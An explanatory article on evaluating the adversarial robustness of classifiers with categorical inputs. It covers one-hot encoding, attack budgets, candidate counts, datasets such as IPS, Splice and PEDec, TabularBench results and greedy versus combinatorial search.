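# Testing adversarial robustness on categorical data: datasets, attack success rates and fixed budgets

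## How robustness is tested when inputs are categories

A classifier is a program, usually trained on labelled examples, that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, it might classify a loan application as "will repay" or "will default", or a network log as "attack" or "normal traffic". Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the correct answer when someone deliberately alters the input to make it fail. Researchers began studying such alterations around 2004, starting with emails worded to get past spam filters. The field grew large about ten years later, after researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify an image. Most of the field's methods still come from work on images.

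Many classifiers take lists of categorical features as input rather than images. Each feature has one of a fixed set of values. Intrusion detectors use types of system event, diagnostic models use coded test results, and gene classifiers use nucleotides. In *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) point out that such values are mutually exclusive and have no intrinsic order. For example, a nucleotide can't be partway between A and C, and C is no closer to A than T is.

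To test robustness on categorical data, researchers change a few of an input's categories and look for a change that makes the system's answer wrong. They search deliberately because random trials seldom find such changes. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

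### One record and its encoding

For example, a loan application might have three features with four possible values each. Employment can be employed, self-employed, retired or unemployed. Housing can be owner, tenant, lodger or with family. The purpose of the loan can be car, education, repairs or business. The applicant is an employed tenant who wants a loan for a car. The correct class is "will repay", and the classifier predicts it.

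A neural network computes with numbers, so the record needs a numerical form. One-hot encoding gives each feature a vector with one position per category and puts a 1 in the position of the category that applies and 0 in the others. "Car" becomes [1, 0, 0, 0], "tenant" becomes [0, 1, 0, 0], and the whole record fills twelve positions. Most combinations of values in those positions do not describe an application. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, treat an altered record as invalid if a categorical feature holds a value other than 0 or 1, has more than one active position, or has none. A valid change from "car" to "business" must therefore change the first position to 0 and the fourth to 1.

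Many models then replace each category with an embedding, a learned vector of numbers. For example, "car" might become (0.2, −1.1) and "business" (1.4, 0.3). Bao and colleagues define an indicator b that equals 1 if feature i takes category j and 0 otherwise, and the model receives the product of b and the embedding of category j. An attacker can change the indicators but not the embeddings.

Suppose that changing the loan's purpose from "car" to "business" makes the classifier predict "will default", although this applicant would repay a business loan too. The altered record is an adversarial example, an input altered within the allowed changes so that the classifier gives a wrong prediction. The test's designer chooses the allowed changes, which are the altered inputs permitted for a given original. They might include every category of every feature, or exclude features that an applicant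 could not plausibly alter.

### The attack problem

Xu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, state the task as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x), subject to ‖x′ − x‖₀ ≤ ε

Here x is the original record, y its correct class and f the classifier. S(x) is the set of allowed changes. The loss L measures how badly the classifier's output fits the correct class, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that class. The expression ‖x′ − x‖₀ counts the features on which x and x′ differ, and ε is the budget, the largest number of features the attack may change. The switch from "car" to "business" counts as one change, even though it alters two one-hot positions.

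An attack that selects candidates only by their loss can miss one that the classifier gets wrong. With three classes, one candidate may leave the classifier with probabilities of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.30 for each of the others. The answer is still right, and the loss is 0.92. A second candidate may give 0.45 to the correct class and 0.55 to one wrong class. The answer is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.80, so the attack would choose the first candidate.

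*AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) avoids the difficulty by maximising the confidence gap instead of the loss. The gap is the highest confidence in any wrong class minus the confidence in the correct class. The two candidates score −0.10 and +0.10, and any score of zero or more counts as a flipped answer. With only two classes, the loss and the confidence gap rank candidates in the same order.

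### Why image methods do not carry over

The standard attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual form, in which the budget limits how much any pixel may change, for example by 4/255 of the brightness range. The attack computes the gradient to find whether slightly increasing each pixel would raise or lower the loss. It moves every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range, and repeats. Against an undefended network, the median image needed only three steps, each a quarter of the budget. The procedure works because every intermediate point is also an image.

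There are no valid values between two categories. If loan purpose is one-hot encoded, moving a quarter of the way from "car" to "business" gives [0.75, 0, 0, 0.25], which is not a loan purpose. Rounding does not help. The constrained attacks of Silva and colleagues set the highest position to 1 and the rest to 0, which turns this vector back into "car".

The distances used for images also work poorly on categories. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) observes that changing a one-hot category produces a large, fixed Euclidean distance. The distance is √2 whichever two categories are involved, so it can't be used to tell which change is milder. Limiting the largest change at any single position, as image budgets do, works even worse. Any change of category moves a position by exactly 1, so a budget below 1 permits no altered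 application and a budget of 1 permits all of them.

Counting changed features is the natural replacement, but the count ignores what each change means. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) give the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature changes, but a lender might rightly reject the applicant because of it.

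For a neural network with categorical inputs, gradients can be computed at the one-hot vector or at the embedding, but they may not accurately predict the effect of a full change of category. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), an attack on text classifiers, represents a swap from category a to category b as a vector with −1 at a's position and +1 at b's. The estimated change in loss is then the gradient at b minus the gradient at a. If the gradient is 0.1 at "car" and 0.9 at "business", the estimate for that swap is 0.8. This estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly over the whole swap, which may not be true. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* argues that the same problem affects embeddings, because the gradient approximates the attack objective well only near the original embedding, and replacing even one word can move the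 input outside that region. Attacks on categorical data can therefore use gradients to choose which swaps to try, but they cannot follow gradients in small steps to a solution, and the exact effect of a swap is known only after running the classifier on the altered record.

### How many candidates a budget allows

If no small steps exist, the obvious alternative is to try every allowed record. For n features with d categories each, the number of candidates follows from two choices. An attack that changes exactly k features can pick them in C(n,k) ways, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Each chosen feature can then take any of the d − 1 categories that it does not have now, which gives (d − 1)^k combinations. Adding up every number of changes within the budget gives

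number of candidates = Σ (k from 1 to ε) C(n,k) (d − 1)^k

For the loan application, the formula gives 3 × 3 = 9 candidates with one change. Two changes add 3 × 9 = 27, and three changes add another 27. The total is 63, which matches the 4³ = 64 possible records minus the original. The formula assumes that every category is allowed; a narrower S(x) leaves fewer candidates.

Two datasets that Xu and colleagues attacked show how much the number of features and the number of values per feature matter. Splice contains gene fragments described by 60 features, each with 5 possible values. IPS contains records from an intrusion prevention system described by 20 features, each with 1,103 possible values.

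| Changes allowed | Loan record (n = 3, d = 4) | Splice (n = 60, d = 5) | IPS (n = 20, d = 1,103) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 240 | 22,040 |
| up to 2 | 36 | 28,560 | 230,758,800 |
| up to 3 | 63 | 2,218,640 | about 1.5 trillion |

For Splice, one change gives 60 × 4 = 240 candidates, and pairs of changes add 1,770 × 16 = 28,320. For IPS, one change gives 20 × 1,102 = 22,040 candidates, and pairs add 190 × 1,102², or about 231 million. IPS has a third as many features as Splice but about 8,000 times as many candidates at a budget of two, because the number of alternative categories per feature is squared when two features change. At 10,000 evaluations a second, checking every candidate at this budget takes about three seconds for one Splice record and more than six hours for one IPS record, and the check has to be repeated for each record in the test set.

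A fast method that finds the best attack on every classifier is unlikely to exist. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that finding the best set of at most m changes is NP-hard for a general classifier, and even for some convex ones. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. The result applies when the budget can grow with the input. If the budget is small and fixed, the number of modified inputs to check is polynomial in n and d, and checking them all is sometimes practical, as the Splice column suggests. Otherwise, an attack can check only a small share of them and may miss those that change the classifier's prediction.

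### Four measures

Four percentages describe the outcome of a test. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example within the budget. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, but other papers count differently. Adversarial accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right after the attack. True robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every allowed change, including changes that no attack finds.

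Suppose a test set has 1,000 applications and the classifier gets 900 right. An attack with a budget of two changes per application causes the classifier to get 360 of those 900 wrong. Clean accuracy is 90%, the attack success rate is 40% of the correctly classified inputs, and adversarial accuracy is 54%. When the success rate is measured on correctly classified inputs, adversarial accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate, here 0.90 × 0.60. If a complete enumeration of the allowed changes then showed that 450 of the 900 can be misclassified, true robust accuracy would be 45%.

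Published papers define "robust accuracy" inconsistently. Jung and Szyller use it for the share of inputs still classified correctly after an attack, while Doldo and colleagues use it for the share that stay correctly classified under every permitted change. The two measures differ by the share of inputs for which adversarial examples exist but the attack found none.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

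A successful attack proves that an input is not robust at the budget used, since anyone can run the classifier on the altered record and check the result. If an attack fails without trying every candidate, the input may still not be robust at that budget.

The loan application shows how a failed attack can mislead. Suppose the budget is two changes and only one of the 36 candidates, with "lodger" for housing and "business" for purpose, flips the answer. An attack tries all nine single changes and finds no flip. It keeps the change that raised the loss most, say from "car" to "education", and tries the six ways of adding a second change. After evaluating 15 records without trying the one that flips the answer, it reports a failure. The tester counts the application as correctly classified under attack, although it is not robust.

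Every truly robust input survives every attack, but some inputs that are not robust survive as well. Adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only bring it closer to the true value. A tester can also run several attacks and count an input as correct only if it survives them all, which can lower the bound but never below the true value. The bound holds as long as every counted attack success stays within the allowed changes. Silva and colleagues note that some evaluations also score invalid examples, and accuracy measured that way may fall below the true value.

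Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under every permitted substitution, and the gap between them can be very large. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) compares the two on text classifiers trained on adversarial examples. A model that reads film-review sentences character by character had 74.9% accuracy under the HotFlip attack, but 25.8% when the researchers tested every permitted substitution. About half of the test inputs therefore had an adversarial example that HotFlip missed. The two figures were much closer for a word-level model on the same data (76.8% and 74.6%) and a character-level model of news articles (85.5% and 81.6%), so nobody could have identified the first model as the weak one from the HotFlip results alone.

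Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because establishing it requires showing that no attack works, and a list of failed attacks never fully shows that. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) makes the same point about a single input, where a stronger attack might succeed after the first has failed. A lower bound on robustness requires a certificate, a proof that no allowed change within the budget alters the answer.

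### What the attack can use

Attacks also differ in their access to the classifier. A white-box attack can use the model's gradients, while a black-box attack can use only its outputs, which may be class probabilities or just the predicted label. Each evaluation of the classifier by a black-box attack is a query. Orsini and colleagues propose a black-box testing service. The model's owner supplies test records with integers in place of the category names, and the service receives a label and a confidence for each record it submits. Dyrmishi and colleagues add a grey-box category for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

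True robust accuracy is the same whether or not an attacker has access to the model's gradients, and a black-box attack with enough queries could compute it exactly by trying every allowed perturbation. Gradients reduce the number of queries needed. HotFlip uses them to rank all single swaps after one forward and one backward pass through the network, while an attack without gradients would need 22,040 queries to do the same for an IPS record.

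Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume an attacker with full knowledge, since a model that withstands such an attacker also withstands a less informed one, while the reverse does not hold. A particular gradient-based attack can still be weaker than one that uses only the model's outputs. Xu and colleagues ran both kinds on the same IPS classifier with a budget of one change. The attack that picked the feature using gradients succeeded on 41.53% of inputs and took about 2 seconds on average. The attack that picked it by trying changes and measuring the loss succeeded on 66.11% and took 38.5 seconds. Their own method, which also uses gradients but searches over probabilities for each category, succeeded on 67.56% and took 14 seconds.

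## The datasets and classifiers used in the tests

Between them, Bao et al. and Xu et al. attacked classifiers on seven categorical datasets. Four come from specialist fields: intrusion prevention logs (IPS), gene sequences (Splice), malware reports (PEDec) and health records (EHR). The other three are text: news articles (AG's News), business reviews (Yelp-5) and film reviews (IMDB). A budget of five changes covers a quarter of an IPS record but only a thousandth of a PEDec record, so a success rate means little without a description of the records and the classifier's performance before the attack.

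Most of the classifiers are neural networks of two kinds. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters along the input and combines their outputs. The two teams measured the clean accuracies in the table on their own models.

| Dataset | Records | Features per record | Values per feature | Prediction | Classifier | Clean accuracy |
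|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 242,467 | 20 events | 1,103 | threat level (3) | LSTM | 92% |
| Splice | 3,190 | 60 positions | 5 | type of junction (3) | LSTM | not reported |
| PEDec | 30,972 | 5,000 signatures | 2 | malicious or benign | small CNN | 94% |
| EHR | 7,314 | up to 200 visits | 4,130 codes | heart failure or not | LSTM | 93.2% |
| AG's News | 127,600 | characters | 70 | topic (4) | character CNN | 91.3% |
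| Yelp-5 | 700,000 | words | whole vocabulary | star rating (5) | LSTM | 61% |
| IMDB | 50,000 | words | synonyms of each word | positive or negative | LSTM; CNN | 84.5%; 84.8% |

Splice and the three text datasets are public. IPS comes from a security vendor, PEDec uses files submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal, and the EHR records come from an earlier study of heart failure prediction.

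### What one record contains

An IPS record is a sequence of 20 events from the vendor's intrusion prevention product. An event might be an unauthorised login or the discovery of malware on a machine. The classifier reads the sequence and rates the threat as common, intermediate or urgent.

A Splice record is a gene fragment of 60 nucleotides around a possible splice junction, where the cell cuts a non-coding stretch out of the gene's transcript. The classifier predicts whether the middle of the fragment is the start of such a stretch, its end, or neither. Xu and colleagues list five values per position, although DNA has only four nucleotides. The fifth presumably marks an ambiguous reading. If so, an attack that swaps a nucleotide for the fifth value shows that an ambiguous reading could mislead the classifier, but not that a mutation could.

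PEDec describes how Windows programs behaved when run. It covers 20,000 harmless programs and 10,972 malicious ones from 152 malware families, submitted to VirusTotal between 2018 and 2020. Each label rests on the verdicts of more than 21 antivirus engines, which probably excludes many borderline programs. Each feature records whether the program showed one of 5,000 behavioural signatures chosen by human experts, so it has only one alternative value. Changing one feature gives 5,000 candidates and changing two gives about 12.5 million, far fewer than the 231 million for IPS, even though a PEDec record has 250 times as many features.

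EHR fits the usual definition of a categorical feature less well. Each patient has between 4 and 200 medical visits, and each visit can have several diagnosis codes from a list of 4,130. Bao and colleagues store a separate indicator for every code at every visit and pad short histories with empty visits, so each patient has 826,000 indicators. Their formulation lets an attack insert, delete or substitute codes. A budget of six could therefore mean six codes or six visits, which are very different limits if a visit has a dozen codes.

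In the text datasets, the experimenter decides what counts as a feature, so one change can alter a character, a word or a whole sentence. Xu and colleagues treat each character of an AG's News article as a feature with 70 possible values, so most changes look like typing errors. For Yelp-5 and IMDB, the features are words. Orsini and colleagues use FakeNewsNet, a collection of 778 real and fake news articles, and treat each sentence as a feature whose possible values are paraphrases generated by another model.

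### Conflicting descriptions of IPS

Two papers each describe the IPS dataset inconsistently, which complicates comparisons of results. Xu and colleagues introduce it as having 20 features with 1,103 possible values each, but later write, in discussing running times, that each record has more than 1,000 categorical features. Bao and colleagues also first describe 20 events with 1,103 candidates for each, then refer in an appendix to "1103 attributes".

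The most likely explanation is that both papers confuse features with values. The same appendix lists 4,130 attributes for EHR, which is the number of diagnosis codes. The difference matters for the budget because changing five of 20 events replaces 25% of the record, whereas changing five of 1,103 would replace less than 0.5%.

The mix-up also undermines one of Bao and colleagues' checks. Their attack uses gradients to pick features. To show that its choices are sensible, they report that the five features it picked most often on IPS were all among the 20 most sensitive, but any five features would meet that test if IPS has only 20.

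The number of records is also unclear. Xu and colleagues first give 242,467 for IPS and 3,190 for Splice, but later leave both out of a defence test because each has "no more than 1,000" samples. They may have meant the records they attacked, in which case a success rate near 67% would have a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

Orsini and colleagues use logs from the same kind of source for a different task. Their IPS data come from 35,000 sessions, and their classifier is DeepLog, an LSTM-based detector that reads ten events and predicts the next one. DeepLog raises an alarm if the real next event is not among its predictions. Its clean accuracy is 95% when its nine most likely events count as predictions. With a budget of five changes, an attacker can rewrite half of this input, but only a quarter of the 20-event record.

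The two versions also split training and test data differently. Orsini and colleagues drew the two sets from different machines. Bao and colleagues split their records at random, so events from one machine could end up in both sets and make the classifier look more accurate than it would be on a new customer's network. In their systematic review of attacks on tabular models, Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that studies often preprocess the same dataset differently and end up with different numbers or types of features.

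### Clean accuracy sets a ceiling

The Yelp-5 classifier gets 61% of reviews right, so its adversarial accuracy would be 61% even if every attack failed. Bao and colleagues define their success rate over all test records. If the 39% of reviews that the classifier already gets wrong count as successes, an attack that changes nothing would have a 39% success rate.

Yelp-5 is also an unusual target because its classes have an order. An attack succeeds whether it moves a prediction from five stars to four or from five stars to one. Four-star and five-star reviews often use the same words, so some attacks may succeed with very little manipulation.

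The problem is worse for LIAR, a dataset of 12,791 short statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Orsini and colleagues merged its six ratings into true and false and trained six detectors, whose clean accuracy ranged from 57% to 62%. Their area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random false statement above a random true one, was between 0.46 and 0.56, where guessing would give 0.5. Attacks cut the detectors' accuracy drastically, but the detectors had hardly learned to separate true from false, so the result is weak evidence of how attacks would affect a detector that works.

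High clean accuracy in one part of a system can mislead too. Orsini and colleagues also tested DeepLog on HDFS, a public dataset of logs from more than 200 cloud machines. DeepLog's nine most likely events included the real one 99% of the time, but the intrusion detector built on those predictions caught only 55% of abnormal sessions, with false alarms on 0.13% of normal ones. Almost half of the abnormal sessions therefore escaped detection without any adversarial change. When only the single most likely event counted as a match, the detector caught 63% of abnormal sessions but raised false alarms on 31% of normal ones.

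### How sensitivity is spread over the features

The number of features and values determines how many candidates an attack faces, but not how many of them work. That depends on which features the classifier relies on. Bao and colleagues measured this reliance by changing one feature at a time. For feature i of record x, they define the sensitivity as

FSᵢ = f_w(x with only feature i changed) − f_w(x)

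where f_w is the classifier's confidence in a wrong class w. They averaged the result over all records and plotted it for every feature of IPS, EHR and PEDec. They left out Yelp-5 because its vocabulary is too large.

In IPS, feature 19 has an average sensitivity above 0.5, and every other feature is below 0.2. In EHR, feature 31 averages 0.24, and most of the others are below 0.04. In PEDec, all 5,000 signatures have similar average sensitivities, between 0.435 and 0.502.

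Bao and colleagues conclude that changing feature 19 alone is enough to attack IPS. This is correct for a single record with a sensitivity above 0.5, because a class with more than half of the confidence must be the classifier's answer. But an average sensitivity above 0.5 doesn't mean that the change works on every record. If the change raises the wrong class's confidence by 0.95 on half of the records and by 0.07 on the rest, the average is 0.51, but the change may flip only half of the answers. Xu and colleagues' best attack on their own IPS classifier succeeded on about two thirds of inputs with one change, which is consistent with a dominant feature that works on many records but not all.

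The peak may come from the order in which the LSTM processes the log. Feature 19 is the last of the 20 events if the numbering starts at zero, and the second to last if it starts at one. An LSTM's output often depends heavily on its most recent inputs. If that is the cause, the weakness comes from the classifier as much as from the data, and a model that processes all the events at once might not have it. Bao and colleagues tested only the LSTM on IPS, so their figures can't separate the classifier's effect from the data's.

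The profile affects what a test measures. On IPS, an attack does well if it finds feature 19 quickly, and the success rate is already high at a budget of one. The choice of allowed changes matters just as much. If a tester decided that an intruder could not alter feature 19, the remaining features would all have sensitivities below 0.2, and the same classifier would look much more robust. On PEDec, by contrast, removing any one signature would make almost no difference.

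Bao and colleagues saw a related effect when they tuned the parameter that controls how often their attack tries features it has rarely changed before. Raising it from 2 to 8 increased the success rate on EHR from 89% to 93% at a budget of four, since a wider search is more likely to reach the few features that matter. On PEDec, the same increase left the success rate at 75% and the number of queries unchanged.

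The PEDec values seem too high. If flipping any single signature raised the confidence in the wrong class by almost half on average, one or two changes should defeat the classifier on a large share of programs. Yet Bao and colleagues used a budget of 14 changes on PEDec in their main comparison, against five or six on the other datasets, and attacks still failed on some programs. Their plot may show another quantity, such as the confidence after the change, instead of the difference in the formula. The flat shape would still suggest that no signature matters much more than the others, but the values shouldn't be compared directly with those for IPS and EHR.

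The profiles have two further limits. First, the definition doesn't specify which replacement to use. This makes no difference for PEDec, where each signature has only one alternative, but an IPS event has 1,102. An average over all replacements could be small even if one event type changes the prediction every time. Second, on any dataset, changing one feature at a time misses combinations. In the loan example, only "lodger" together with "business" made the classifier predict a default, so housing and purpose could both have low sensitivities and still produce a successful attack when changed together.

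### What text and tables can tell about each other

An attack that needs only a list of features and their possible values can run on both reviews and event logs. Bao and colleagues used the same method on Yelp-5 and IPS. On Yelp-5 they also ran TextFooler and TextBugger, which rely on properties of language such as word similarity and so have no obvious use on the event types in IPS. Results on text can therefore show whether a general search method works and how much more computation it needs as the number of candidates grows.

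Text datasets are less useful for judging how robust a classifier of tables is, because words have synonyms. A tester can permit only replacements that preserve the meaning, and then any changed answer is clearly an error. For IMDB, Xu and colleagues built lists of such replacements and also required correct grammar. The lists are imperfect. In one of their examples, the permitted replacements for "good" include "bad". If an attack made that swap in a favourable review, the classifier might be right to change its answer. One of their altered reviews has "expects great" where the original had "looks great". Xu and colleagues consider the meaning of their examples intact, but a reader would notice something wrong with that sentence.

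Categories in a table usually have no synonyms. The words "tenant" and "lodger" are close in meaning, but "car" and "education" are different purposes for a loan. Some defences for text assume that words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, and Xu and colleagues point out that this assumption is hard to apply to general categorical data. A good result for such a defence on IMDB is therefore no reason to expect a good result on diagnosis codes.

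Text is also repetitive. A favourable film review may praise the acting, the plot and the music in separate sentences, so a classifier can still use the others if one is removed, whereas a table may record an important fact in only one column. But a column means the same thing in every record, so an average sensitivity for "housing" is easy to interpret. An average for the nineteenth word of a review is of little use to a tester, because that word might be "the" in one review and "terrible" in the next.

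Unlike the loan application, none of the seven datasets is a table with a different set of values in each column. IPS uses the same event types at all 20 positions, and EHR uses the same codes at every visit. Splice uses the same small alphabet at every position, although each position has a fixed meaning relative to the junction. PEDec has fixed columns, but all of them are yes-or-no. Much of the evidence on categorical attacks therefore comes from sequences and applies only indirectly to credit or insurance tables.

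### Robustness of different classifiers on tables

The classifiers also differ from those used in practice. Bao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tested only LSTMs and CNNs. For tabular data, many practitioners prefer tree ensembles such as random forests and XGBoost, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. A tree applies a series of checks, such as whether the purpose of the loan is "business", and its output stays constant until the result of one of them changes. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack cannot use it. Tree ensembles can still be vulnerable, because changing one category can alter the results of checks in many trees at once, and an attack that queries the model can find such a change.

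The largest comparison of neural networks on tables comes from Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, a public benchmark with more than 200 trained models. They looked for open, real-world datasets with two classes and known relationships between features, and found five that qualified:

| Dataset | Task | Records | Features | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | detect botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 99.3 / 0.7 |
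| LCLD | score credit requests | 1,220,092 | 28 | 80 / 20 |
| Malware | detect malicious software | 17,584 | 24,222 | 45.5 / 54.5 |
| URL | detect phishing addresses | 11,430 | 63 | 50 / 50 |
| WiDS | predict survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 91.4 / 8.6 |

The seven categorical datasets do not include IPS, Splice, AG's News or Yelp-5. All four have more than two classes, so the benchmark's rules would have excluded them.

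Simonetto and colleagues trained five architectures on each dataset. TabTransformer and TabNet weigh features against each other using attention, a mechanism also used in large language models. STG learns gates that switch features on or off, RLN adds a learned form of regularisation, and VIME first trains on a task that needs no labels. The attack, CAA, first runs a fast gradient method. On records where that fails, it runs a slower genetic search, which keeps a population of altered records and repeatedly recombines the most promising ones.

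The next table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under the attack, in per cent, for models with standard training.

| Dataset | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 93.6 → 8.9 | 94.4 → 10.8 | 92.5 → 49.5 | 93.3 → 58.0 | 93.4 → 11.0 |
| LCLD | 69.5 → 7.9 | 68.3 → 0.0 | 67.0 → 2.4 | 66.4 → 53.6 | 67.4 → 0.4 |
| WiDS | 75.5 → 45.9 | 77.5 → 60.9 | 72.3 → 50.3 | 77.7 → 50.3 | 79.8 → 5.3 |
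| CTU | 95.3 → 95.3 | 97.8 → 94.1 | 95.1 → 40.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 | 96.0 → 0.0 |

On the phishing data, the clean accuracies of the five models are within two percentage points of each other, but their accuracies under attack range from 8.9% to 58.0%. Anyone choosing a model by clean accuracy alone would have picked RLN, which lost almost nine tenths of its correct answers under attack. On the intensive care data, TabNet had the highest clean accuracy and by far the lowest accuracy under attack.

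No architecture is robust on every dataset. RLN did best on WiDS but dropped to zero on LCLD. VIME came second on URL, but on CTU it lost more than half of its accuracy while three other models lost almost none. On the malware data, every model kept at least 93%. A claim that one type of network is more robust than another therefore needs evidence from several datasets.

After adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated during training, TabNet's clean accuracy on LCLD was 0.0%. A model that gave every credit request the same answer would score either 20% or 80% on the full dataset, and reversing the answers of a model that was always wrong would make it perfect. A score of zero makes more sense if the accuracy covers only one class, probably the one that the attacker wants to flip. In that case, a model that called nearly every address in URL malicious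 would look both accurate and robust. Interpreting TabNet's 99.5% clean accuracy and 91.8% accuracy under attack on URL after adversarial training would then also require its accuracy on harmless addresses.

Simonetto and colleagues' figures include exceptions to their claim that adversarial training improved adversarial accuracy in all cases. It raised STG's adversarial accuracy from 58.0% to 90.0% on URL, but on LCLD STG's adversarial accuracy fell from 53.6% to 12.1% and its clean accuracy fell from 66.4% to 15.6%. Among the models also trained on extra synthetic data, adversarial training brought clean and adversarial accuracy closer together, and on LCLD the correlation between the two rose from 0.15 to 0.76.

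Synthetic data alone had no consistent effect. The researchers tried five generative models and a simple method called Cutmix, which builds a new row by mixing the features of two rows from the same class. With adversarial training, Cutmix was the best choice in 7 of 20 pairings of dataset and architecture, more than any generative model. In four pairings, the model without synthetic data did better than every model with it.

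These results transfer only partly to categorical attacks. TabularBench limits the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered record, and most of its tables mix numbers with categories. Changing one category moves a one-hot encoded record by √2, so if the one-hot values must stay at 0 or 1, a budget below √2 rules out category changes. The attack can then change only numbers, such as the length of a web address. A model that resists these small numeric changes could still fail when one category replaces another.

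Some evidence suggests that architecture matters for swaps too. Orsini and colleagues attacked four detectors on FakeNewsNet by replacing up to 35% of the sentences in an article. Three had clean accuracies between 82% and 85%, which fell to 43%, 24% and 13% under the same greedy attack. The test set had only 157 articles, so each figure has a sampling error of up to eight points, but the gap between the best and worst of the three is much larger. These detectors also differ in their embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the embeddings or the architecture caused the gap.

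### How much of the field the tests cover

Dyrmishi and colleagues counted the datasets that researchers had used to test attacks on tabular models up to early 2025. They searched four academic databases for new attacks, followed citations, and found 53 studies that describe 61 attacks. The studies used 61 different datasets. More than half appear in only one study (the review gives the number as 32 in one place and 34 in another), and only five appear in more than four.

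Twelve studies use one dataset, 22 use two, and the remaining 19 use between three and six. The studies share so few datasets that a reader can seldom tell whether a new attack succeeds more often because it searches better or because it was tested on an easier dataset. Public code would let others rerun the attacks on common data, but the review's tables list code for only 21 of the 61.

Twelve of the datasets date from before 2010, and the oldest, a set of iris flower measurements, is from 1936. Some datasets, such as the iris measurements and another on the chemistry of wines, can show that an algorithm runs but have no plausible attacker. Intrusion, phishing and fraud data do have real adversaries, although Dyrmishi and colleagues caution that the older collections may no longer reflect current attacks.

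The range of tasks is narrow too. Of the 61 attacks, 58 target classification, and most classification work considers only two classes. With two classes, pushing the model away from the correct class always pushes it towards the other one. IPS has three threat levels, and an intruder would want an urgent threat to be classified as common. An attack that gets it classified as intermediate counts as a success in the usual test but may not help the intruder much.

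Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that few studies examine how the type of model or the choice of embedding affects robustness. The gap was widest for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which developers pretrain on a very large number of tables. A user supplies labelled rows from a new table as context, and the model classifies a new record without further training. When Dyrmishi and colleagues finished their search in March 2025, they described the adversarial properties of this in-context learning as completely unexplored.

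A foundation model complicates the test because its prediction depends on the labelled rows it receives as context as well as on the record being classified. Whether an attack within the budget succeeds on a record might depend on which 500 labelled loans the model received. A tester would have to state which rows these were and whether the attacker could alter them. If the attacker can add a false row to the context, the number of changed features in the record no longer measures the whole attack.

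## How attacks search for a change that flips the answer

A budget of two changes allows about 231 million altered versions of one IPS record, and most attacks test only a small share of them. An attack usually ranks the features, tries new categories for the highest-ranked ones, and stops when the answer flips or the budget runs out. The success rate therefore depends on the search as well as the classifier.

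### Two changes that work only together

Greedy search makes the best single change at each step and keeps it. In the loan application, it misses the one pair of changes that flips the answer, "lodger" with "business". Suppose the classifier's confidence in "will default" is 0.20 for the original record, and anything above 0.50 flips the answer. These are the altered applications that matter:

| Changes | Confidence in "will default" |
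|---|---|
| none | 0.20 |
| purpose to education | 0.35 |
| employment to self-employed | 0.30 |
| housing to lodger | 0.22 |
| purpose to business | 0.18 |
| education and lodger | 0.37 |
| education and self-employed | 0.45 |
| business and lodger | 0.70 |

No other single change raises the confidence, and no other pair exceeds 0.45. With a budget of two, greedy search keeps "education", adds "self-employed" to reach 0.45, and fails. In the pair that works, one change barely raised the confidence on its own and the other lowered it. A real classifier could behave like this if lodgers who borrowed to start a business often defaulted, while other lodgers and other business borrowers usually repaid.

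### Ranking the features first

Xu and colleagues compare four attacks that work in two stages. The first stage gives every feature an impact score and selects the ε features with the highest scores. The second stage searches for new categories on those features only.

A loss-guided attack scores a feature by replacing its category with each alternative, running the classifier each time, and taking the largest change in loss. A gradient-guided attack computes the gradient once, at the original record, and scores each feature by the size of its gradient.

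The second stage can also work in two ways. It can try every combination of categories on the selected features, or it can go through the features one at a time and fix the category with the highest loss before moving on. The options combine into four attacks:

- Search Attack (SA) ranks by loss and tries all combinations.
- Greedy Attack (GA) ranks by loss and fixes one feature at a time.
- Gradient-guided Search Attack (GSA) ranks by gradient and tries all combinations.
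- Gradient-guided Greedy Attack (GGA) ranks by gradient and fixes one feature at a time.

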